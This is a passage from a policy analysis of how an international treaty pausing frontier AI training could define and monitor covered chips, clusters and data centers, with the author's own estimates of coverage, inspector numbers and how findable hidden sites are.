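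For these reasons the memory test works best as an addition to the US performance tests for data-center chips. A treaty could cover a chip if it met those tests, or if it had high-bandwidth memory and a TPP of at least 1,000. The performance tests would cover the L40, the L40S and the server version of the RTX PRO 6000, while the memory test would add the H20 and V100. A few weaker server cards, such as the A10, would meet neither test.

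This combination would cover about 31 million accelerators with 42 million H100-equivalents, almost the entire inventory. Inspectors would need only about 70 more checks per 100-day round than under the US rule alone to guard against a run of 10^26 operations. If a tenth of the H20s and V100s are in holdings of 16 to 64 chips, the register would gain roughly 3,000 to 13,000 small owners (own estimates). Most of these new owners would probably hold V100s, since many V100s are in universities and laboratories, while Chinese technology companies bought most of the H20s.

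A treaty could achieve much the same result by lowering the US rule's performance limit for data-center chips to about 1,790. But that limit depends on how a company markets a chip, whereas memory type is a physical feature that an inspector can confirm. A rule based on memory also gives the treaty body an earlier point of control, at the production of high-bandwidth memory. Only a few companies make this memory, and the treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues would already monitor its production. Comparing memory deliveries with the number of finished accelerators could reveal chips that never entered the register.

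IFP also proposed a limit on memory bandwidth, which regulators could adjust more easily as chips improved. This would work less well for a treaty. The RTX 5090 reads about 1.8 terabytes a second from its GDDR memory, twice as much as a V100 and more than Google's TPU v6e or the first version of the A100. A bandwidth limit high enough to spare the RTX 5090 would still cover the H20 but miss those other three accelerators (own comparison from the manufacturers' specifications).

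Neither version measures how dangerous a chip is for training. Scher and colleagues consider memory less important than the number of operations per second, and the memory test would not cover a room full of RTX 5090s. The test is useful because, for now, it identifies hardware built for data centers. That could change if makers of gaming cards returned to high-bandwidth memory, though they have little reason to while AI companies are buying so much of it.

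## Counting clusters: the proposed limit of 16 H100s

The MIRI draft treaty covers chips only in clusters that exceed 16 H100-equivalents of computing capacity or 1,280 gigabytes of accelerator memory. It sets no minimum speed or memory type for a single chip. This rule would cover roughly 21,000 to 77,000 clusters, which together hold 95 to 99% of the world's accelerator capacity, and very few gaming cards (own estimates). Most of those clusters would be small, and Scher and colleagues expect the smallest to be hard to find.

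### Which sets of chips the draft covers

The draft treats chips as one cluster if they meet any of three conditions: they are in the same place, the connections between their machines add up to more than 25 gigabits a second, or they are networked to work together. The last two conditions can join chips in different buildings. Scher and colleagues' examples of covered clusters include three servers with eight H100s each in one building, a group of 32 of Google's TPU v6e chips, Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 (which links 384 Ascend chips), and every supercomputer. Two servers with eight H100s each would be exempt, because the limit applies only above 16 H100s.

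The memory limit equals the total memory of 16 H100s, at 80 gigabytes each. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) explains why MIRI added this limit to its original definition, and describes it as a limit on high-bandwidth memory. But the treaty text uses the term "accelerator memory", which could also include the GDDR memory on graphics cards. The table uses this broader reading.

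| Chip | Chips needed to exceed the computing limit | Chips needed to exceed the memory limit |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia B200 | 7–8 | 7–8 |
| Nvidia H100 | 17 | 17 |
| Google TPU v6e | 18 | 41 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 20–21 | 11 |
| Nvidia H20 | 107 | 14 |
| Nvidia RTX PRO 6000 (workstation) | 32 | 14 |
| Nvidia RTX 5090 (gaming) | 38 | 41 |
| Nvidia RTX 4090 (gaming) | 48 | 54 |
| Nvidia RTX 4060 (gaming) | 262 | 161 |

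(All figures are own calculations from the manufacturers' specifications.)

Counting clusters solves two problems with the performance lines. Huawei's chips all fall below a one-H100 line, but they count toward the cluster limit like any other chips. The H20 falls outside the US rule, but 14 of them exceed the memory limit. Their combined arithmetic speed is only about that of two H100s.

Gaming cards would fall below the limit because their owners rarely have more than one or two. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) says an H100 has 3 to 10 times the capacity of most consumer PC hardware, so it would take about 48 to 160 home computers to make a covered cluster. Ordinary gaming cards are weaker than that range implies. It would take 210 to 510 cards with an average TPP of 500 to 1,200 to exceed the computing limit, though 107 to 161 cards with 8 to 12 gigabytes each would exceed the memory limit (own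 calculations). No household has close to that many, so the treaty body wouldn't need to decide which gaming card models to exempt.

Some places, such as a large internet café, an animation studio or a distributor's warehouse, do have that many cards and could qualify if the treaty counted gaming cards as AI chips. The draft's definition allows this because it can include hardware designed for other purposes that someone could repurpose for AI. Covering warehouses might be useful, because a bulk buyer would go there. But the draft doesn't require common ownership, so a literal reading would also cover an apartment block whose residents together own a few hundred gaming computers. A final text would need to require that the chips have the same owner or operator, or be working together.

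The limit also allows fewer chips as they get faster. Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, found that the speed of each chip in the leading AI supercomputers grew 1.6-fold a year. If that continued, a single new accelerator would exceed 16 H100-equivalents in about four years (own calculation), so the cluster limit would cover even individual new chips. The draft's ban on research into faster chips would slow this growth.

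### Why most of the capacity comes first

Scher and colleagues would bring clusters above 10,000 H100-equivalents under monitoring on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10, those above 100 by day 100, and all other covered clusters within two years. The treaty body would never register single H100s.

They argue that this order secures most chips quickly, although most clusters come later. Their chart assumes that cluster sizes follow a Pareto distribution, which describes quantities with a few giants and a great many small members, such as personal fortunes. In a Pareto distribution:

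number of clusters larger than x = A / x^α

Here A sets the number of clusters, and α determines how quickly that number grows as size falls. If α is 0.6, there are about four times as many clusters above 1,000 H100-equivalents as above 10,000. If α is 0.8, there are about six times as many. Since the additional clusters are about a tenth of the size, each tenfold step down in size adds many clusters but less capacity than the step before. If α were 1, every step would add the same capacity, and the argument for starting with the largest clusters would be much weaker.

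Scher and colleagues fitted their curve to data from Pilz and colleagues but did not state its exponent, α, so the estimates here use a rough new value. State of AI's *Compute Index* lists publicly known clusters of H100-generation chips. The largest has 200,000 chips and the tenth largest has 6,144, counting Meta's two clusters separately, which gives an α of about 0.66. Koopmanschap and Barten cite estimates of the number of data centers by size that imply an α between 0.4 and 1.0, but these include data centers of every kind (own calculations).

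The next table uses 0.6 and 0.8. It assumes a world stock of 42 million H100-equivalents, with no cluster above 1 million and none below one. The capacity in clusters larger than x is then:

capacity = A × α / (1 − α) × (1,000,000^(1−α) − x^(1−α))

The value of A is whatever makes the total come to 42 million.

| Clusters above this size (H100-equivalents) | Under monitoring by | Number of clusters (own estimate) | Share of accelerator capacity (own estimate) |
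|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | Day 1 | about 420–435 | 64–84% |
| 1,000 | Day 10 | 1,700–2,800 | 80–94% |
| 100 | Day 100 | 7,000–18,000 | 90–98% |
| 16 | Year 2 | 21,000–77,000 | 95–99% |

On these assumptions, Scher and colleagues are right. The 2% or less of covered clusters that are due on the first day hold most of the world's capacity. The clusters due last, those between 16 and 100 H100-equivalents, make up two-thirds to three-quarters of covered clusters but hold only 1 to 5% of the capacity.

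With an α of 1, the treaty would cover 190,000 clusters, and monitoring would reach only a third of capacity on the first day and half by day 10 (own calculation). That looks too pessimistic, because seven companies with very large data centers held more than three-quarters of the world's capacity at the end of 2025.

The number of small clusters is much less certain than the share of capacity in large ones. Pilz and colleagues included only systems with at least 1% of the capacity of the largest one at the time, which in March 2025 meant about 2,000 H100-equivalents. Estimating the number of 16-H100 clusters therefore means extending the curve to systems 125 times smaller than that cutoff. The dataset also covers only 10 to 20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity, including 43% of Meta's but none of Apple's, and it covers governments better than companies. Owners have more reason to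 announce a huge cluster than a modest one, so the true α could well be higher than public lists suggest.

Better data may not arrive soon. Epoch AI has deprecated *GPU Clusters*, the successor to the Pilz dataset, and now directs readers to a database of large data centers. The figure of 21,000 to 77,000 at least overlaps with the earlier estimate of 10,000 to 40,000 small owners under the US performance rule, which used different assumptions.

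### Moving the small clusters

Under the draft, countries must register every covered cluster and put it in a declared site that inspectors can monitor. The site should be within 12 hours' travel of an airport with international flights. Existing data centers above 10,000 H100-equivalents could mostly stay where they are, but clusters below 1,000 would have to move into a manageable number of larger sites. Owners would keep their chips and use them remotely, much as cloud customers do now. Governments could offer to buy the chips or subsidize the electricity. They could also buy broken chips at a reduced price to make sure nobody repaired them.

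By the estimates above, 19,000 to 74,000 clusters have between 16 and 1,000 H100-equivalents. Together they hold 2.2 to 6.3 million H100-equivalents. At about one kilowatt each, these would need 2 to 6 gigawatts of capacity in other data centers (own estimates). Scher and colleagues acknowledge that countries might have to build more capacity to house them.

The draft gives conflicting deadlines for this work. Its main text requires countries to find, list and consolidate all covered clusters within 120 days, but its detailed timetable allows two years for the smallest. If one inspector spent two days supervising each move, finishing in 120 days would take 550 to 2,100 inspectors, and finishing in two years would take 90 to 345 (own estimates). The second range is much closer to the 280 inspectors the IAEA had in 2021. The 120 days are probably for owners to report their clusters, and the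 two years for moving the smallest and searching for any that owners failed to report.

Another problem is that the rule requiring 14 days' notice of transfers has no minimum size. Someone selling a single H100 would have to wait for the treaty body's approval, although no other duty applies to that chip. If gaming cards counted as AI chips, anyone selling a used one would have to wait too. The notice rule should probably apply only to covered clusters and to sales large enough to create one.

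Once the chips are in declared sites, Scher and colleagues want continuous monitoring. Inspectors would initially have ongoing physical access, supported by tamper-proof cameras and measurements of power, heat and network traffic. Owners would have to switch off any chips whose use nobody could verify. As a precedent for the monitoring, they cite the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which stations two resident inspectors at each commercial nuclear plant. Stationing two inspectors at each of the 1,700 to 2,800 sites above 1,000 H100-equivalents would take 3,500 to 5,600 people for the day shift alone, which is 12 to 20 times as many inspectors as the IAEA has (own estimate).

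Random checks for missing chips would need a similar number of inspectors. Detecting the loss of enough chips for a run of 10^24 operations would take 3,700 to 3,900 inspectors, about as many as a treaty covering every accelerator would need (own calculation). Resident inspectors could make many of these checks as part of their ordinary work.

### Looking for clusters that nobody declared

Scher and colleagues rate how well eleven methods of finding chips would work for clusters of each size. They give separate ratings for a country's own authorities and for foreign governments checking on that country. The table lists the methods they consider very useful.

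| Cluster size (H100-equivalents) | For domestic authorities | For foreign verification |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | Mandatory reporting, sales records, inspections, interviews, satellites and aircraft | Mandatory reporting, sales records, inspections, satellites and aircraft, power monitoring, black-market monitoring, whistleblowers |
| 1,000 | Mandatory reporting, sales records, inspections, interviews | Mandatory reporting, sales records, inspections, black-market monitoring, whistleblowers |
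| 100 | Mandatory reporting, inspections, interviews, payments to owners, sting operations, black-market monitoring | Mandatory reporting, sales records, inspections, black-market monitoring, whistleblowers |
| 16 | Mandatory reporting, payments to owners, sting operations, black-market monitoring | Mandatory reporting, sales records, black-market monitoring, whistleblowers |

Satellites and power monitoring are the first detection methods to stop being useful as clusters get smaller. At 16 H100-equivalents, even inspections are only somewhat useful, since an inspector needs a reason to visit a particular address. The other methods available to domestic authorities depend mostly on the owner's cooperation or on catching a sale. A company that legally bought two or three servers before the treaty and never tries to sell them would escape both sting operations and black-market monitoring.

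Inspectors should be able to find that company through sales records. Scher and colleagues suggest collecting several years of records from chip designers, distributors and server makers. They rate these records as very useful to foreign governments looking for clusters of 16 H100s but only somewhat useful to domestic authorities, even though foreign inspectors might see only samples. They may have had a different target in mind for each rating. A secret state program would have to buy from a supplier at some point, and a few large purchases are easier to trace than thousands of small ones that have since changed hands. The lower rating seems more accurate for small private clusters.

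Foreign governments could also ask for a challenge inspection, a visit to a suspected site at short notice. The draft limits these to 20 a year in each country, and both the United States and China must agree to each one. The host country then has 24 hours to grant access. During that time, officials may watch the site and search vehicles that leave, which should be enough to stop anyone from emptying a large data center. But 20 visits a year are too few to search tens of thousands of possible small sites, so they would only be useful for following up on good tips.

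### What the exempt chips could train

The draft would leave the largest exempt cluster, 16 H100s, unmonitored. Scher and colleagues calculate that this cluster, using 8-bit arithmetic, would take 7.3 days to reach 10^22 operations, where monitoring begins, and two years to reach 10^24.

They consider this acceptable. Someone could exceed the lower threshold without the treaty body noticing, but models of that size have so far appeared harmless, and two years is impractically long for a prohibited training job. The same 16 chips would need about 230 days to match the compute used to train GPT-3 and about 1,000 years to match that used for Grok 4 (own calculations).

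However, the draft has a third threshold, which the explanation of the 16-H100 limit leaves out. It bans further training above 10^23 operations on any model that existed before the treaty. The rule exists because developers have already released the parameters of many powerful models, and a treaty cannot recall them. This threshold is a tenth of the one for new models, and an exempt cluster of 16 H100s could exceed it after 73 days (own calculation). Chips that can train with 4-bit numbers, such as Nvidia's Blackwell generation, could halve all of these times if developers made such training work reliably.

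A developer who controls many exempt sets could also combine them. This would be illegal, because the draft counts sets that work together as a single covered cluster. The table shows what the combined sets could do if nobody noticed and linking them caused no loss of speed.

| Sets of 16 H100s | H100s | Operations in 100 days | Hardware cost at 2025 prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 1.4 × 10^23 | $0.5 million |
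| 8 | 128 | 1.1 × 10^24 | $4 million |
| 74 | 1,184 | 1.0 × 10^25 | $37 million |
| 732 | 11,712 | 1.0 × 10^26 | $366 million |

(All figures are own calculations, using Scher and colleagues' price of about $500,000 for 16 H100s.)

Sets in different buildings would be slower than this, but the first two rows are still uncomfortably close. The limit protects well against one owner acting alone with 16 chips. Without that slowdown, however, eight such sets could complete a prohibited run in 100 days. A run of 10^26 operations would take more than 700 sites, each with its own rent, power bill and technicians, which would give whistleblowers and investigators far more opportunities to expose it.

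Worldwide, sets of 16 H100-equivalents or fewer hold an estimated 0.3 to 2.1 million H100-equivalents, not counting gaming and workstation cards. That is nominally enough for 29 to 180 runs of 10^26 operations in 100 days (own estimates). But the chips are spread across roughly 90,000 to 630,000 separate holdings that average three or four H100-equivalents each, so it would be misleading to treat them as a usable stockpile. The memory limit would bring some of them under the treaty. Gaming cards add 8 to 24 million H100-equivalents, nearly all of them exempt, but they are even more scattered.

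Undeclared clusters above the limit are a more worrying source of uncovered compute. A hidden cluster of 117 H100s could complete a run of 10^24 operations in 100 days without linking any sites. If only 1% of the 7,000 to 18,000 clusters above 100 H100-equivalents stayed hidden, there would be 70 to 180 hidden clusters of that size (own calculation).

### Whether 16 is the right number

Scher and colleagues chose 16 H100s partly to avoid catching people by accident, since very few individuals own $500,000 worth of AI chips. They also thought that smaller clusters would be less and less feasible to find. They expect clusters of 100,000 chips to be easy to find and those of 10,000 to be fairly easy, but they are unsure about 1,000 and think that finding clusters below 100 "may start to become quite difficult". They describe their limit of 16 as "likely to be challenging".

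Koopmanschap and Barten are more pessimistic. They conclude that a treaty body could still find most undeclared sites of about 10,000 H100-equivalents, which is 625 times the draft's limit (own calculation), but that its chances drop sharply for smaller sites.

A limit can be useful even when it is below the cluster size that inspectors can reliably find. It makes an undeclared cluster illegal, which gives suppliers, landlords and employees a reason to report it and authorities grounds to seize it. Most universities and companies would probably comply, since they could keep using their chips remotely. But a foreign government would have little assurance that the register included all the smallest clusters it was meant to cover. The draft's 16-H100 limit is therefore best understood as a rule for domestic law, while governments' confidence in each other's compliance would depend on checks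 of much larger clusters.

Scher and colleagues say the limit might have to fall to 8 H100s. That would double the time a single exempt cluster needs, to about four years for 10^24 operations and 146 days for 10^23. A developer trying to complete 10^24 operations in 100 days would need 15 separate clusters instead of 8. The number of covered clusters would rise by half to three-quarters, to between 32,000 and 134,000, but coverage would grow by only 0.1 to 0.6 million H100-equivalents (own estimates).

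The actual increase would depend on how manufacturers package their chips. H100 servers usually hold eight, so the change would mainly add owners with exactly two servers and still exempt those with one. If the memory limit were also halved, to 640 gigabytes, it would cover any server with eight H200s. A server with eight B200s already exceeds the limit of 16 H100s.

The case for a limit of 8 looks weak at the start of a treaty. It would add the clusters that are hardest to find and make a prohibited run only somewhat harder to assemble. The case for a limit of 100 is stronger than Scher and colleagues allow, because it would remove two-thirds to three-quarters of the clusters from the register while giving up coverage of 1 to 5% of capacity. But a legal, unmonitored cluster could then complete a prohibited run in 117 days, which would make the ban on such runs nearly meaningless. As long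 as the treaty bans training at 10^24 operations, a limit near 16 makes sense.

The limit would have to fall as algorithms improved. If the compute needed for a given ability kept falling threefold a year, a limit of 16 H100s at signing would have to drop to about 5 after one year and to less than 2 after two (own calculation). By then the treaty body would have just finished registering clusters of 16, and a single B200 would be over the limit. Under the draft, the head of the treaty body could lower the limit immediately in an emergency, for up to 30 days, and the United States and China would then have to approve the change for it to last. Although the limit could be lowered quickly, the search for the newly covered clusters would have to start from the beginning.

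The right limit also depends on how small a training run the treaty prohibits. A proposal by Al Ramiah and colleagues, one of several others that Koopmanschap and Barten examine, would ban training above 10^25 operations. Two more, *A Narrow Path* by Miotti and colleagues and Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human*, would ban it only above 10^27. They would start regulating clusters at 10^17 and 10^18 operations a second respectively, which equal about 100 and 1,000 H100s in 16-bit arithmetic (own calculation).

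Scher and colleagues' reasoning can be extended to other bans. If a prohibited run should take at least two years on the largest exempt cluster, a ban at 10^25 operations allows a limit of 160 H100s, a ban at 10^26 allows 1,600, and a ban at 10^27 allows 16,000 (own calculations). Of these three sizes, Koopmanschap and Barten expect a treaty body to find most undeclared sites only at 16,000 H100s, and even there they cannot rule out a well-concealed site.

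## Counting facilities: lines from 100 to 10,000 H100s and above

A treaty that covered only sites with at least 10,000 H100-equivalents would apply to about 430 sites, which hold 64 to 84% of the world's accelerator capacity (own estimates). The 10,000 line is also close to the smallest size at which outsiders can reliably find an undeclared site. But a legal, unmonitored site just below the line could complete a run of 10^26 operations in about 117 days.

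### Two proposals converted into chips

*A Narrow Path* and Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* both set limits in operations per second. In Koopmanschap and Barten's list of proposals, *A Narrow Path* requires a license above 10^17 and prohibits anything above 10^19, while Aguirre's limits are 10^18 and 10^20. The table converts all four limits into numbers of H100s. Using 8-bit arithmetic halves the number of chips needed to reach each limit.

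| Operations a second | What the limit does | H100s, 16-bit (own calculation) | H100s, 8-bit (own calculation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^17 | *A Narrow Path*: license required | 101 | 51 |
| 10^18 | Aguirre: stricter verification | 1,010 | 505 |
| 10^19 | *A Narrow Path*: prohibited | 10,100 | 5,050 |
| 10^20 | Aguirre: cap on running a model | 101,000 | 50,500 |

The last row is really a limit on each running model, not on a facility. Koopmanschap and Barten list it beside the 10^19 prohibition, but Aguirre applies it to inference, the running of a finished model. A site with a million H100s could comply by running many models separately, as long as no single model used more than about 100,000 of them. Inspectors could not verify this by counting chips, so they would have to monitor what the chips compute.

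Aguirre's lower limit applies to hardware, specifically chips joined by fast connections. Chips in such a cluster would need regular permission from a remote "governor", which would receive data about their use. Aguirre expects that software and firmware updates could impose many of these requirements on existing chips, and that later chips would have more robust versions built in. This would reduce the number of inspection visits, but it works only on chips whose owners install the update, so it would not help inspectors find a hidden site.

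Both proposals start regulating training runs at 10^25 operations, well below their ban at 10^27. Comparing those numbers with the speed limits shows how much margin each proposal leaves. The yardstick's assumptions (8-bit arithmetic at 50% utilization) give an H100 almost exactly its peak 16-bit speed, so the training limit divided by the speed limit gives the time a site needs:

10^25 operations / 10^17 operations a second = 10^8 seconds, or about 3.2 years

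The prohibitions in *A Narrow Path* also imply a time of 10^27 / 10^19 = 10^8 seconds. Aguirre's limits imply 10^7 seconds, or 116 days (own calculations). A site just too small for Aguirre's stricter verification could therefore reach the registration level for training runs in under four months, while one just too small for a license under *A Narrow Path* would need more than three years. The wider margin in *A Narrow Path* seems much better, but it requires covering four to six times as many sites.

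Applying the 10^19 prohibition to whole sites would also be drastic, because governments would have to shut or shrink the sites that hold most of the world's AI computing. Epoch AI now puts the largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2, at 1.1 million H100-equivalents, about 110 times the limit. Huawei's data center in Horinger, with 7% of that capacity, would exceed it too, at about 78,000 H100-equivalents (own calculations). If the prohibition applied only to linked chips, owners could keep their sites by dividing the networks, but inspectors would have to check the connections between chips.

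### How many sites are above each line

The usual source for the number of data centers is a 2023 industry survey by Konstantin Pilz and Lennart Heim. As Koopmanschap and Barten report, it estimated that 335 to 1,325 data centers worldwide had more than 10 megawatts (MW) of power, with 70% confidence, and that 10,000 to 30,000 had more than 0.1 MW. Pilz and Heim thought the first range was probably too low, because their data missed some Chinese sites and some that companies run for themselves. They gave no figure for 1 MW, but the midpoint between their two estimates on a logarithmic scale would be 1,800 to 6,300 data centers above that level (own estimate).

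These are data centers of every kind, and many contain no AI chips. The table estimates the number of AI sites by extending the cluster-size curves used for the MIRI draft, with the same assumptions and a world stock of 42 million H100-equivalents. It treats each cluster as one site.

| Line (H100-equivalents) | All data centers of roughly that power, 2023 | AI sites, September 2026 (own estimate) | Share of accelerator capacity covered | Left below the line (million H100-equivalents) |
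|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10,000–30,000 | 7,000–18,000 | 90–98% | 0.9–4.3 |
| 1,000 | 1,800–6,300 | 1,700–2,800 | 80–94% | 2.5–8.4 |
| 10,000 | 335–1,325 | 420–435 | 64–84% | 6.5–15 |
| 100,000 | no estimate | 60–84 | 39–60% | 17–26 |

The estimate of 420 to 435 sites above 10,000 H100-equivalents is misleadingly narrow because the two curves happen to cross near that size. With flatter and steeper curves (α from 0.4 to 1) and a stock of 35 to 50 million, the range widens to 250–520 sites (own estimate).

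Epoch AI's catalog, a newer survey, allows a partial check of the estimate of 60 to 84 sites above 100,000 H100-equivalents. It covers 96 AI data centers, mostly in the United States, with a combined 15.1 gigawatts of IT power (the power available to computing equipment, excluding cooling). The average is 157 MW per site, or roughly 120,000 to 200,000 H100-equivalents at the efficiency of the largest sites (own calculation). If most of the 96 are near that average, the estimate may be somewhat low.

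China has many more sites than Epoch AI's list suggests. Strider, a commercial intelligence firm, identified 207 AI data centers owned by Chinese organizations, of which 106 were operating. Strider and SCSP's *China AI Infrastructure Surge Report* (2025) cites a research institute linked to the Chinese government that counted more than 250 built or announced by mid-2024. The report projects their total capacity at more than 750 billion billion operations a second. That would average the equivalent of about 3,000 H100s per site across 250 sites, measured in 16-bit arithmetic (own calculation). A typical Chinese site would then be subject to Aguirre's stricter verification but fall well below the 10,000 line. A treaty that covered only the largest sites would again burden the United States much more than China.

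Rodriguez and Cox's summary of Plan A, a proposal for a US–China agreement, puts about 99% of AI-relevant compute in "large, declarable data centres". The estimates above support that figure only if "large" includes sites with a few dozen H100s, or if ownership is even more concentrated than the curves assume.

### The inspection work

Declared sites above 10,000 H100-equivalents would be fairly easy to inspect, since there are only about a third as many as the sites and other locations in the IAEA's inspection program. The next table applies the sampling rule to the loss of enough chips for a run of 10^26 operations in 100 days.

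| Line (H100-equivalents) | Checks per 100-day round | Sites visited per round |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9,700–10,500 | 1,450–2,550 |
| 1,000 | 8,600–10,100 | 1,050–1,500 |
| 10,000 | 6,900–9,100 | 410–430 |
| 100,000 | 4,200–6,500 | 60–84 |

(All figures are own estimates.)

Lowering the line from 10,000 H100s to 100 would multiply the number of registered sites by 17 to 41 but the number of visits by only about 3.5 to 6, because inspectors would rarely pick a small site. Staffing for continuous monitoring would grow in proportion to the number of sites, since each needs its own staff. Two resident inspectors at each site would take about 850 people at the 10,000 line, three times the IAEA's inspectorate, and 14,000 to 36,000 at the 100 line (own estimates).

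A less obvious drawback of a high line is that violators would not need to hide anything. By the estimates above, 1,300 to 2,400 AI sites have between 1,000 and 10,000 H100-equivalents. Almost any of them could complete a run of 10^25 operations within 117 days (own calculation), yet a treaty with a line at 10,000 would not require any of them to be declared. A facility line this high makes sense only if the training limit is also high.

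The treaty would also need to define a facility. Epoch AI counts nearby buildings as one data center if they share a hardware owner or an operator and, as a rule of thumb, are less than 10 kilometers apart. It doesn't require a network connection between them. This definition is sensible for a survey, but a treaty with a line at 10,000 H100s would give owners a reason to build several sites of 9,000 just far enough apart to count separately. A rule that also counted linked sites together, as the MIRI draft does for clusters, would remove most of the benefit of splitting them.

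### Power per H100-equivalent

Researchers often convert between chips and power at one kilowatt per H100, so 10,000 H100s need 10 MW. This conversion is useful for detection because satellites and power records can show a site's heat and electricity use but not how many chips it has.

Actual H100s need more power than that. Nvidia's standard server holds eight H100s and draws up to 10.2 kilowatts, or 1.28 kilowatts per chip. Epoch AI adds 14% for networking and other computing equipment, which brings IT power to 1.45 kilowatts per chip. The site as a whole needs another 20 to 40% for cooling and other overhead.

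For Nvidia's Blackwell systems, Epoch AI multiplies the power of the chip alone by 1.74 to get IT power. A Blackwell chip in those systems draws up to 1.2 kilowatts and does the work of about 2.5 H100s:

1.2 × 1.74 / 2.5 ≈ 0.83 kilowatts per H100-equivalent

Epoch AI's figures for Colossus 2 and the Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, imply 0.85 and 0.81 kilowatts, so the calculation fits real sites well. The table compares these chips with two other large sites. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* gives the Nebraska site's current capacity and a projection for 2028.

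| Chips or site | IT power per H100-equivalent (kW) | Whole-site power for 10,000 H100-equivalents (MW) | H100-equivalents at a 10 MW site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 1.45 | 17–20 | 4,900–5,700 |
| Amazon, New Carlisle | 1.27 | 15–18 | 5,600–6,600 |
| Google, Omaha, 2026 | 1.19 | 14–17 | 6,000–7,000 |
| Nvidia Blackwell systems | 0.83 | 10–12 | 8,700–10,100 |
| Google, Omaha, projected for 2028 | 0.44 | 5–6 | 16,000–19,000 |

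(All figures are own calculations.)

With today's chips, 10,000 H100-equivalents need about 10 MW or more, including cooling. The usual conversion from H100-equivalents to power was too low for the H100 and is now about right for Blackwell. It will soon be too high if Epoch AI's projection for Omaha is a good guide, although part of the projected efficiency gain there may come from replacing old TPUs.

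If searchers can find sites above 10 MW, the computing capacity a violator could hide below that limit rises with each generation of chips. The limit corresponds to about 10,000 H100-equivalents now and would correspond to closer to 18,000 in 2028. But a violator benefits only if it can get the new chips, so tracking chips from the factory would largely prevent this.

### How findable an undeclared site is

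Koopmanschap and Barten base their conclusions about detection mainly on cooling equipment, which most clearly distinguishes a data center from an ordinary building when seen from above.

At 10,000 H100-equivalents, a site typically has an array of cooling towers or a large plant of water-cooled chillers. Such equipment is economical only above 5 to 10 MW. The computing fits in a building of about 2,000 square meters, and it is unusual for a building that small to have so much cooling equipment. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings above 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of smaller ones.

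A site with 1,000 H100-equivalents can use air-cooled chillers of the kind found on hospitals, hotels and supermarkets. A site with 100 fits in a 12-meter container with ordinary air-conditioning units, which 43% of US commercial buildings also have, so nothing in a picture would help an analyst identify it.

Koopmanschap and Barten cite only one test of this reasoning, an image classifier that Joshua Clymer published in 2025. It detected every data center above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four smaller ones (3.2, 1.2, 0.5 and 0.5 MW). One of the 0.5 MW sites was a university cluster.

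Four misses are weak evidence, because a classifier that caught half of all small sites would still miss four in a row about 6% of the time (own calculation). The test also covered no sites between 3.2 and 10 MW, so detection could start to fail anywhere in that range. With Blackwell chips, a 3.2 MW site would hold only about 3,000 H100-equivalents (own calculation).

The perfect score above 10 MW should be treated with similar caution, because Koopmanschap and Barten don't state how many sites it covers. If it covers 20, the classifier's true miss rate for large sites could be as high as 14%, since a classifier with that rate would still have a 5% chance of getting all 20 right (own calculation). They acknowledge that their 10,000 figure is based on a single open-source analysis, and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

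False alarms matter as much as misses, but Koopmanschap and Barten give no false-alarm rate. The United States alone has about 5.9 million commercial buildings. A classifier that wrongly flagged one in a thousand would flag about 5,900 of them (own calculation), while the MIRI draft allows 20 challenge inspections a year.

Searchers can shorten such a list by combining images with other evidence, such as power use. Data centers draw power steadily day and night, which most commercial buildings do not. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, suggest estimating a site's computing from its energy use, but warn that coarse measurements may catch only large violations. Other kinds of facilities can also draw a steady 10 MW. The US government has identified 137 cryptocurrency mining sites with a combined capacity of about 10,300 MW, and smelters,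 paper mills and chemical plants also run continuously. At 100 kilowatts, searchers would have to consider millions of ordinary US customers.

Using both power records and images narrows the list more than using either alone, but by less than Koopmanschap and Barten imply, because they treat the two as independent. A large hospital has a steady electrical load and big chillers for the same reason, so it could easily stay on the list after both checks.

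These methods also differ in how much cooperation they need. Satellites need nobody's permission. Aircraft give a closer view, but a government can refuse to let them fly over, and power records come from utilities. Vibration and sound sensors have to be near a building, so they are useful for confirming a suspicion but not for searching a country.

Koopmanschap and Barten do not expect searchers to reliably detect a site of 10,000 H100-equivalents if its owner is trying to hide it. They conclude that searchers could not rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000, although hiding one at the top of that range would be difficult. They base this on their assessment of the search methods, since nobody has published a test in which one team hid a large data center and another looked for it.

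*Verifying International Agreements on AI* treats satellite images and public information as supplements, and relies more on whistleblowers, staff interviews and national intelligence to show that nobody has a hidden data center. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents needs builders, electricians, technicians and AI researchers, any of whom could reveal it. How well these methods work depends on how many people know about the site and how loyal they are, so their effectiveness is very hard to express as a number of H100s.

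### What Epoch AI's survey has found

Epoch AI's catalog is the best evidence of what a determined outsider can find. On December 3, 2026, it covered 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90% interval of 30 to 79%, up from the 15% that Koopmanschap and Barten reported.

The catalog's total grew faster than its share because the world's stock was also growing. It rose from about 3 million H100-equivalents to about 19 million (own calculation). The five largest sites now have 4.4 million between them, more than the whole catalog had at the earlier date.

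The power figures are consistent with a share near 46% or somewhat below it. At 0.8 to 1.3 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, 15.1 gigawatts would power 12 to 19 million H100-equivalents, or 28 to 45% of the estimated world stock (own calculation). The two methods share some assumptions about chip efficiency, so the power figures do not independently confirm the share.

Epoch AI starts with news reports, company statements, social media posts and commercial databases, then confirms each site with satellite images and permits. It looks for cooling equipment outside the building, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation together. When researchers knew only that Amazon was building in Madison County, Mississippi, they searched images of the area for cleared land, found likely buildings and recognized them by comparison with an Amazon site in Indiana. They have also found sites by accident,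 such as Amazon and Microsoft data centers they came across while looking into a Meta data center in Ohio.

But most of these companies filed permits and often announced their plans, and a secret government project might do neither. The survey therefore shows how well the method works on owners who aren't hiding, which is probably the best case.

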